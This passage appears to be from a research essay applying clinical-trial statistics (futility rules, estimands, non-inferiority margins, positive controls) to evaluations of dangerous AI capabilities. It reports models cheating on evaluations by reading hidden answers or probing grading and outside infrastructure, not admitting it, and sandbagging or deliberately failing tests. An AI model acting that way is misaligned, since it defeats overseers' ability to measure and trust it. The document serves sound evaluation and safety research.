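Under the new null hypothesis, the evaluator tries to show that the capability is absent, and "futility" means that this attempt will probably fail. The evaluator then stops trying to clear the model, and the developer adds safeguards.

Take the fixed plan of 181 attempts, which clears a model if four or fewer succeed. If four of the first 20 attempts succeed, the model can pass only if the other 161 all fail. Even a model with a true success rate of 1% would manage that only about 20% of the time, so the evaluator might reasonably stop. (Beta spending could set this boundary too, with needless safeguards as the type II error.)

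Stopping early for futility can't cause a false clearance, because a model passes only if the evaluators reject the null hypothesis that it is dangerous. The non-binding futility rules that drug regulators prefer therefore suit this test well. If the evaluators run out of money, patience or time before launch, they have not cleared the model.

Medicine has a similar design for mid-stage trials, which investigators use to decide whether to test a drug in a larger, more expensive trial. *Interpreting a Bayesian phase II futility clinical trial* (Beall, Cassarly and Martin, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial of a treatment for bleeding around the brain. The null hypothesis is that the treatment raises the share of patients with a good outcome by at least nine percentage points. Rejecting it ends the drug's development, so a type I error here means discarding a useful drug. In simulations with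 500 patients, the trial made that mistake 9.2% of the time and correctly rejected a useless treatment 80.5% of the time. If investigators can't reject the null hypothesis, they conclude only that the data don't rule out a worthwhile benefit, and the drug can go on to the larger trial.

The same caution applies when an evaluator can't clear a model. That result doesn't show the model is dangerous, because the test may have been too small. With a limit of 30 attempts, no model could pass at the 5% level, because even 30 straight failures would leave a 21% chance of a false clearance. Every model would get safeguards, and evaluators would learn nothing about which ones needed them. Neyman thought that an experiment with almost no power was not worth performing.

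Repeated testing undermines a strict error rate, as it does in a drug trial, because each test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. The developer should therefore report every test or combine them in one sequential test.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation adequate. If outside experts find the justification inadequate, regulators could require the developer to halt. This would extend the developer's burden of proof beyond the success rate and address a gap in the statistical version, which takes the scaffold as given.

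### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applied much the same reasoning without a formal error rate. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it. The company acknowledged that this might mean adding safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

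The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it had to have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft.

Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Others could also use Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, without the models' usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that a score up to 2.8 times that of the internet-only group would keep risk acceptable, and that five times would add significant risk.

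| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 |

These intervals assume nine people per group and treat Anthropic's published spreads as standard deviations. Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The intervals support that decision, because an evaluator whose null hypothesis was "2.8 times or more" could reject it for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. If the published spreads were standard errors instead, the evaluator could not reject it for either model.

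Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 looks less secure than its caution about Opus 4. The trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. The model also scored 55% and 63.5% on two long virology tasks. Anthropic regarded scores below 50% on these tasks as ruling out the capability and scores above 80% as evidence for it. It noted that Sonnet 4 was still below 80%, but a developer trying to show that a model lacks the capability needs scores below 50%. Anthropic also relied on Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to an older model and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

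Anthropic had reasons for the safeguards besides the test results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had already decided, after its previous release, to protect its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to be ready and to learn how to improve the safeguards. Opus 4 therefore shows a developer acting under uncertainty, but it is not a clear example of a test result triggering a rule.

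In their outside review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the tests couldn't rule it out. They also noticed that a threshold of five times the internet-only score would be 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, and an evaluator who treated models as safe until they did would have cleared them all.

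OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for that level of capability. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

### When caution is expensive

Even modest safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate work, so the company offered exemptions to vetted users, such as researchers whose work overlaps with harmful uses. It could also remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Because the drawbacks were limited and reversible, adding safeguards after a "cannot rule out" finding was an easy choice.

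The same finding can have much more disruptive consequences. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could neither meet the ASL-3 standard nor find adequate interim measures, it would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and pause training of comparable or stronger models. OpenAI also paused some internal work because of its doubts about Astra.

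In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy, in part because of this problem. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Larger studies, including a long laboratory trial, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had been able to implement ASL-3 safeguards by itself, but thought that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without cooperation from other companies and governments. Because it was uncertain about the risk, it also had a weak case for asking them to act. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

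Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 that month shows how the response can vary with how much work a precaution takes. One threshold was whether a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report, as the standard for that threshold required, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. Writing a report takes relatively little work. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model needed the next level of protections, and that the company had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey. Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

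A more expensive safeguard can justify a looser standard of proof for clearing a model, because using it needlessly costs more relative to the harm from a false clearance. If a pause costs ten times as much as a filter and the danger is the same, the evaluator in the running example would need about 56 fewer straight failures to clear the model. But developers reserve their most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, so the harm from a false clearance usually rises too. A developer who wants to relax the standard because a pause is expensive should therefore have to show that the cost of the safeguard has risen faster than the danger.

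## What exactly does an elicitation result measure?

The running example has so far sorted every attempt into success or failure, but real attempts often end in other ways. Suppose the evaluator runs the model 100 times and gets these results:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Legitimate success | 5 |
| Success by a prohibited shortcut, such as reading the answer from the grading software | 3 |
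| Refusal | 10 |
| Budget ran out before the model finished | 20 |
| Plain failure | 62 |

An evaluator who counts only the legitimate successes gets a success rate of 5%. Counting the shortcuts as well gives 8%. Leaving out the refusals and the cut-offs, because the model never made a full attempt, gives 5 out of 70, or 7.1%. All three rates are calculated correctly, and more attempts would make each one more precise without settling which is right.

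Statisticians call the quantity a study is designed to estimate its estimand. As with elicitation, it can be hard to say exactly what a drug trial measures, and regulators now expect investigators to define the estimand before they design the trial.

### Why drug regulators wanted estimands

In most drug trials, some patients stop taking the drug, some add another medicine, and some die before the final measurement. ICH's 1998 guideline on trial statistics, E9, recommended the intention-to-treat principle, under which investigators follow every patient to the end and compare the groups as randomised, even if patients abandon their treatment. But *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) explains that many investigators who reported an intention-to-treat analysis had stopped following patients who quit. They may have estimated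 what the drug would do if nobody quit. Two trials that both report an intention-to-treat analysis could therefore measure different things.

In a report on missing data, an expert panel of the US National Research Council had also called for clearly defined estimands. According to *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials* (2019), statisticians then widened the discussion to anything that happens to patients after randomisation and affects what a trial measures. ICH drew on this work for E9(R1), its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019).

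The framework centres on intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or whether it exists. If a patient takes an extra painkiller, the pain score reflects both drugs. If the patient dies, there is no score. ICH treats a missed appointment as missing data, because the patient was in some amount of pain that day and nobody recorded it. Investigators deal with missing data in the analysis.

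ICH lists four attributes of an estimand: the treatment (and its alternative), the population, the variable measured in each patient, and a summary of that variable across the population. Some sources count five, a confusion that goes back to the draft EMA released for comment, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2017). The draft also listed four attributes, but it included the handling of intercurrent events and left out treatment. ICH added treatment to the final version and stopped listing intercurrent events separately, since defining the other attributes precisely already deals with many of them.

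Remiro-Azócar and colleagues still count the handling of intercurrent events as a fifth attribute, as do Fang and Jin (2025) in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, think ICH didn't intend this. In *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, December 2025), an industry working group asked ICH to clarify the point. Either way, investigators have to say how they will handle each kind of event.

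### Five ways to handle an intercurrent event

ICH describes five strategies, and a trial may use different ones for different events:

- **Treatment policy.** Investigators use the final measurement whatever happened along the way. In a diabetes trial, they compare blood sugar at the end even if some patients added another medicine. This can't work for death, because no later measurement exists.
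- **Hypothetical.** Investigators estimate what would have happened without the event. In some cancer trials, patients in the control group may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. A health service that doesn't yet offer the drug may want to know how those patients would have fared without it.
- **Composite.** The event becomes part of the outcome. A patient who stops a drug because of its side effects counts as a treatment failure.
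- **While on treatment.** Investigators use only what happened before the event. For a drug that relieves the symptoms of dying patients, they measure symptoms up to death.
- **Principal stratum.** Investigators ask about only those patients who would, or would not, have the event. They might ask whether a vaccine makes infections milder among people who would catch the disease even after vaccination.

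A principal stratum is easy to confuse with the patients who actually had the event. Vaccinated people who catch a disease may be frailer than unvaccinated people who catch it, so comparing the two groups mixes the vaccine's effect with differences between the people in them.

Hernán and colleagues criticise several of the strategies. "While on treatment" specifies which data to use but doesn't define a question. Nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum, so doctors can't act on results about them. Some hypothetical scenarios are unrealistic, such as patients continuing a drug despite serious side effects. Hernán and colleagues would rather have investigators write out the protocol of a trial that would answer their question, including when patients may stop or switch. A patient who stops for a reason the protocol allows has still followed the treatment, so the analysis doesn't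 need to correct for the stop.

### The same framework for elicitation

| Attribute | Drug trial | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes | The tasks and threat scenarios that the result should cover |
| Treatment | A drug at a given dose | The elicitation regime: prompts, tools, scaffold, type of access and budget |
| Variable | Blood sugar after a year | Whether an attempt succeeds |
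| Summary | Difference between group averages | Mean success rate, the best rate of any set-up, or the chance of at least one success |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug, adding another, death | Refusals, exhausted budgets, tool failures, prohibited shortcuts |

The population matters because very different models can have the same 5% success rate. If all 100 attempts were at one task, an attacker would need about 14 tries for an even chance of success. If each attempt was at a different task, the model might solve five of the tasks every time and the rest never, and an attacker who needed one of those five would succeed on the first try. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions.

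The treatment includes the budget because extra computation can improve results by itself. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of web-browsing agents in which the gains from an add-on could disappear once the agent without it was allowed more steps.

The choice of summary statistic can also change a score a lot. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised agents' scores on one benchmark by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a success. Reporting the best of several set-ups is riskier because the winner is partly lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true success rate. If an evaluator tries ten set-ups 20 times each and all have a true success rate of 5%, the best will score about 13%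 on average. Rerunning the winner on fresh attempts corrects this.

### What the 100 attempts can and can't show

The strategies explain where the three figures came from:

| What the evaluator does | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts shortcuts, refusals and cut-offs as failures (composite) | 5% | How often does the model do the task properly under this regime? |
| Accepts whatever result each attempt produced (treatment policy) | 8% | How often does the model get a passing result by any means? |
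| Leaves out refusals and cut-offs, and counts shortcuts as failures | 7.1% | How often does the model do the task properly when it makes a full attempt? |
| Asks what would have happened without refusals, cut-offs or shortcuts (hypothetical) | Between 5% and 38% | What could the model do if none of these got in the way? |

The 7.1% figure is a fair description of the 70 attempts that ran to the end, but a poor guide to the other 30. It resembles a per-protocol analysis in medicine, which includes only patients who followed the plan. Hernán and colleagues warn that people often misread such results as the effect the treatment would have had if everyone had followed the plan. Attempts that run out of budget may be hopeless, or the model may have been making slow progress.

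The hypothetical figure would be 38% if all 33 refusals, cut-offs and shortcuts would otherwise have been legitimate successes, and 5% if none would have been. Only new runs can narrow that range. Evaluators can do those runs, whereas doctors usually have to fill in such outcomes with assumptions they can't check. A developer can supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the evaluator can repair a broken tool, close a loophole, or restart a cut-off attempt from its saved state with more tokens.

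The choice can matter far more than in this example. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
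|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmarks and the general trend in AI progress.

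### How common are shortcuts?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports on tests in which models have to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

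Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models didn't do so consistently more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

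AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, and expects that the search missed some, so the true rates are probably higher. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts, and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

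When a model takes a shortcut in a test of hacking ability, the shortcut can itself be evidence of that ability. A model that breaks into the grading server has shown some skill at breaking into servers, whereas one that reads the answer from a badly protected file has shown little that an attacker could use. Evaluators should report the two separately, because counting both simply as failures would discard that evidence.

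### Which estimand should a stopping rule use?

The right estimand depends on the decision. If a developer wants to know whether its safeguards work, a refusal should count as a failure for the attacker, because attackers will meet refusals in real use. This holds only if the testers try as hard as an attacker would to get around refusals. A capability threshold instead concerns whether the model would be dangerous without safeguards. A refusal is almost no evidence of that, so the hypothetical strategy is the better choice.

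Hernán and colleagues' objection to unrealistic scenarios has less force here, because someone could steal a model and train it not to refuse. The scenario still needs limits. ICH asks investigators to justify any hypothetical conditions, and a model with an unlimited budget represents no real attacker. If the budget already matches what the attacker could afford, a cut-off is a genuine failure. If it falls short, the evaluator should run those attempts again with more. (How performance changes with budget is a question of its own.)

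A stopping rule that ignores these distinctions can clear a model too soon. The SPRT chart in the running example clears a model after 72 straight failures. Suppose 22 of those were refusals or attempts with too small a budget, about the same share as in the 100 attempts. If those 22 carry no information about the model's ability, only 50 failures count as evidence, and the likelihood ratio is 0.13. It would have to fall to 0.053 for clearance.

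The result also depends on how the evaluator counts shortcuts. If the model took three shortcuts early on and had no legitimate successes, an evaluator who counted the shortcuts as failures would clear it after 72 attempts, while one who counted them as successes would need at least 192 attempts to clear it and might call it dangerous instead. The evaluator should close the loopholes and rerun those attempts, and shouldn't count them towards clearance until then.

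It would help to follow Hernán and colleagues' advice and write these responses into the elicitation regime before testing starts. The plan could say, for example, that testers will switch to a version of the model that doesn't refuse and repeat any attempt in which a tool breaks. Otherwise, testers could later dismiss an inconvenient success as a shortcut.

### Who has applied estimands to AI?

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, proposed adapting ICH's framework to machine-learning benchmarks. Zhang applied the framework's attributes to AI agents and listed infrastructure failures and exhausted budgets among the intercurrent events. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), a plan for comparing software tools, defines its estimands in advance and counts failed calls in an "intention-to-run denominator", much as a trial counts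 patients who quit.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that makes the fullest use of estimands. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and AI models without safety classifiers, and the rest had only the internet. The main estimand was the difference between the groups in the share of participants who completed three core tasks. It used a treatment policy strategy, which counts people in their assigned group even if they dropped out or broke the rules. The completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, but too few people succeeded in either group to show much about the effect of AI.

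On one of the tasks, growing cells, the choice of population decided whether the result was statistically significant:

| Participants included | Success with AI | Success with internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The 128 who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The treatment was AI access for novices with four hours of training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

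None of these projects used an estimand to decide when elicitation should stop. The framework fits that purpose imperfectly because investigators can describe a trial's treatment in advance, but nobody can describe the best regime a determined attacker might devise.

Intercurrent events are also harder to observe in elicitation. A trial's investigators normally know when a patient has died, but AISI's monitor may miss a shortcut, and a model may fail on purpose without anyone noticing. If one of the five successes counted as legitimate was an undetected shortcut, the 5% should have been 4%.

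Finally, a drug's effect is usually measured as a difference between two groups, while an evaluator often has just one set of attempts. ICH says its principles also apply to trials with a single group. But without a comparison, an evaluator couldn't tell from failures alone that a task was broken, as AISI's was.

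## How could testing show that a capability is absent?

If a trial finds no significant difference between two drugs, the drugs may work equally well, or the trial may have been too small or too badly run to detect a difference. Investigators sometimes need to know which, as when the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug does the same job as the original. DPAG, a department at the University of Oxford, promotes equivalence testing, in which researchers test whether any difference is too small to matter. This distinguishes negligible effects from inconclusive results. An evaluator who has tried many times to elicit a capability and failed needs to make the same distinction.

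### The margin

Only an infinitely large trial could show that two treatments are exactly equal. Investigators therefore choose a margin, the largest difference they will still treat as unimportant, and try to rule out anything larger. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, compare the two designs that use a margin with an ordinary trial:

| Design | What investigators want to show | What the confidence interval for the difference must do |
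|---|---|---|
| Superiority (an ordinary trial) | The new treatment is better | Lie entirely above zero |
| Equivalence | The treatments differ by less than the margin | Lie entirely within the margin on both sides of zero |
| Non-inferiority | The new treatment is not worse by the margin or more | Have its lower end above minus the margin |

The usual way to show equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST. Investigators test the claim that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, then the claim that it is better by at least the margin, each at the 5% level. If they reject both, they conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

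Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and a new drug's cure rate is 2 points higher than the old one's, with a standard error of 4. The 90% interval runs from about −5 to 9 points, so the drugs count as equivalent. With a standard error of 8, the interval runs from about −11 to 15, and the trial is inconclusive. An ordinary test would show no significant difference in either case.

An evaluator needs only one of the two tests used to show equivalence, because it is not a safety concern if a model is worse at making weapons than expected. Non-inferiority testing is therefore the closer match, with the direction reversed to show that the model's capability does not exceed a reference level by more than a set margin.

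### How the FDA derives a margin

Investigators usually run a non-inferiority trial when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with the existing one and hope to infer that the new drug works. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug should have compared with a placebo. If the new drug is worse than the existing one by M1, it may have no effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot be larger than M1.

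The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier placebo-controlled trials of the existing drug, streptokinase, together suggested that it cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that went down to 2.1. The FDA took the cautious figure, 2.1, as M1 and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate compared with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

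M1 comes from old trials, so investigators have to assume that the existing drug still works as well as it did then. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. Its guidance gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials run before beta blockers became standard treatment. Nobody knows whether they help as much in patients who also take the newer drugs.

### Why careless trials find no difference

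A badly run trial is unreliable even with a well-chosen margin. Schumi and Wittes imagine a mix-up in which half of the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old one. The groups would do about equally well, however different the drugs are, so the new drug would fail a superiority trial but very likely pass a non-inferiority trial.

Smaller faults also shrink the difference between the groups, such as patients skipping doses, dropping out or not having the disease in the first place. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials therefore "tend to reward the careless", whereas investigators who want to show a difference have a strong reason to run a careful trial.

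Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect an effect if there is one. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, a trial demonstrates its assay sensitivity by finding one drug better than another. If it finds no difference, investigators have to rely on evidence that similar trials regularly detected the effect in the past, and on the quality of the new trial. For some conditions, such as depression, that isn't enough, because drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

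A better solution is to add a third group, so that the trial includes both a placebo and a drug known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial could have detected an effect. The guideline applies the same reasoning to safety. Investigators who want to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does, because otherwise they can't tell whether the trial could have detected it.

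Reversing the null hypothesis is probably medicine's closest analogue to showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators presume the model is dangerous, which forces them to run enough attempts to reject that presumption. But this doesn't ensure that the attempts are good. A poor prompt, a buggy tool or a tired expert makes a dangerous model look more like an acceptable one, and 59 failures with a broken scaffold reject the presumption of danger just as well as 59 failures with a good one.

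Schumi and Wittes also describe "biocreep", in which investigators show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, then that drug C is not much worse than B, until they approve a drug that may be no better than a placebo. AI developers who compare each new model only with the last one run a similar risk. If they accept each model that scores up to two points higher than its predecessor, the fifth successor could score ten points above the model that experts originally judged safe. Comparing every model with the original would prevent this.

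### What 59 failures rule out

In the running example, the margin is a 5% success rate, the level at which the evaluator counts a model as dangerous. If the model fails 59 times in a row, the evaluator can rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence.

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating how high a success rate could be after n failures and no successes. It puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, because the chance of n straight failures at a small success rate p is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After 300 failures, the limit is 1%. The rule is less accurate for short runs, but the exact limits are easy to calculate. They are 14% after 20 straight failures and 31% after eight.

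Nearly half of all models with a 1% success rate would fail the 59-attempt test. Allowing a few successes helps, at the price of more attempts:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to rule out 5% | Chance that a 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

The protection against false clearance is the same in every row. The extra attempts make an acceptable model less likely to fail the test, which the developer will probably care about more than the public does.

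*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) presents this approach as a general one-sided test for any threshold. It also includes a version based on the SPRT, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. That is close to the saving in the running example.

They then applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Such a finding may still be true. But if a policy depends on a success rate below 1%, and the evaluators ran 50 attempts without a success, they have ruled out only rates above about 6%. Evaluators could avoid the problem by always reporting the upper limit on the success rate, which requires no extra testing.

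### When the danger is rare

The rule of three becomes expensive for rare events. Kaur calculated how many prompts a tester would need, all without a harmful response, to keep the chance of a false clearance below 5%:

| Harm rate to rule out | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these numbers with eight widely used safety test suites. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but the largest has only 2,100 prompts, so none can rule out 0.1%.

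How much a low success rate matters depends on the attacker. At a success rate of 0.01%, an attacker needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. That many attempts would be impractical if each took a week in a laboratory, but may be feasible if a program can check the results.

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. If the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 harmless responses would be weak evidence, because they would shift the odds by less than a factor of two in favour of a rate half as high. Kaur thinks evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few real ones, but the same arithmetic applies whatever the true rate is.

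A more powerful test can provide evidence of absence that a longer one can't. Suppose a team of skilled testers would elicit the capability from 90% of dangerous models and wrongly report success with 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is about as strong as 53 straight failures in the running example. But if the team would also report success with 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because it counts harmless answers as dangerous, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67.

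These percentages are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real team. To use this argument, an evaluator would have to measure how often the team succeeds with models known to have the capability. Kaur found that developers routinely build models suitable for this measurement and almost never report the result.

### Why attempts are often not independent

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent. But test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses or fails on one version will tend to do the same on the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly results within a group agree, then the equivalent number of independent attempts is the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

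Suppose the evaluator in the running example writes six prompts and runs each ten times. If ρ is 0.1, the 60 attempts provide about as much evidence as 32 independent ones. If all of them fail, the evaluator can rule out success rates above roughly 9%, rather than the 5% that 60 independent attempts would give. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a complete run of failures less convincing.

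Reports don't always give enough detail to make the correction. When Anthropic released Claude 2, it reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts had produced harmful responses in about half of its samples. Readers can use these figures to estimate the share of prompts that are dangerous, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would encounter.

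Danger can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that, among AI agents doing ordinary work, the smallest model sometimes caused damage on 7 of 20 tasks and the most capable on only one. On that task, the damage was irreversible but occurred in a minority of runs, so a single audit would miss it 84% of the time.

An evaluator who ran each of those 20 tasks three times would see no damage from the most capable model 59% of the time. The model's rate on one task is 16%, but its average over all the tasks is 0.8%, which would count as acceptable in the running example. To have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once, the evaluator would have to run every task 18 times, or 360 attempts in total.

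Dependence between trials is most serious when a single cause decides every result. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and deliberately fails all of it. Then a dangerous model would fail all 59 attempts, and so be cleared, about 14% of the time, and no number of further attempts could bring that below 10%. A one-in-ten chance that the scaffold is broken has the same effect. Similarly, Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each building on the last, as one trial. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different expert, or at least start afresh with the same one.

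### Positive controls for elicitation

An evaluator can use a positive control to check whether attempts to elicit a capability are all failing for the same reason, such as a flaw in the elicitation method. This means applying the same method to a model known to have the capability and checking whether the method detects it. Repeating the method on the original model would not reveal the flaw.

Password-locked models, like those in *The Elicitation Game*, let an evaluator measure a model's real ability with the password and how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers without it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the score with the password as the ceiling for every other method.

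A control also shows whether the margin makes sense, as M1 does in a drug trial. If a model known to be dangerous succeeds on only 3% of attempts with the evaluator's scaffold, then ruling out a 5% success rate in another model doesn't show that it lacks the capability. The evaluator must either improve the scaffold or set the cut-off below 3%, and ruling out a rate that low takes more than 99 straight failures.

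In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a blinded contest to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag on some tests. The other three were honest, though the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the evaluators. A blue team then spent 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

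Another result may reassure evaluators who only want to know what a model can do. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both recovered their full performance. The honest models sometimes improved as well, which made the method a poor detector of sandbagging, but that doesn't matter to an evaluator looking for the highest score a model can reach.

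The training had to use the same kind of question as the test. Training the models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging didn't work, and neither did training them not to refuse. Evaluators therefore need at least one correct answer to the dangerous task itself. The blue team got its answers from a stronger model, but that won't be possible when the model under test is the strongest available. Human experts may also be unwilling to write a correct answer about weapons.

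Later work has looked for other methods and tougher controls. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that uses about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged examples to shift a model's internal signals towards those it shows when answering honestly. The method fell short on models that had also undergone circuit breaking, which is training that changes a model's internal workings as well as its answers when the password is missing.

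Researchers can easily get examples of honest answers when they know the password that unlocks a model's hidden ability, but a real evaluator doesn't know it. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers write the first words of the model's answer for it, which recovers part of the hidden ability, and use the resulting answers in place of honest ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead develops the controls, which are models that hide the software vulnerabilities they find. Some of these models were trained further to resist the methods that evaluators use.

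Harder controls are useful because a method that succeeds only on easy ones gives false reassurance. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. However, a model that reasons openly about its plan to sandbag might be easier to detect.

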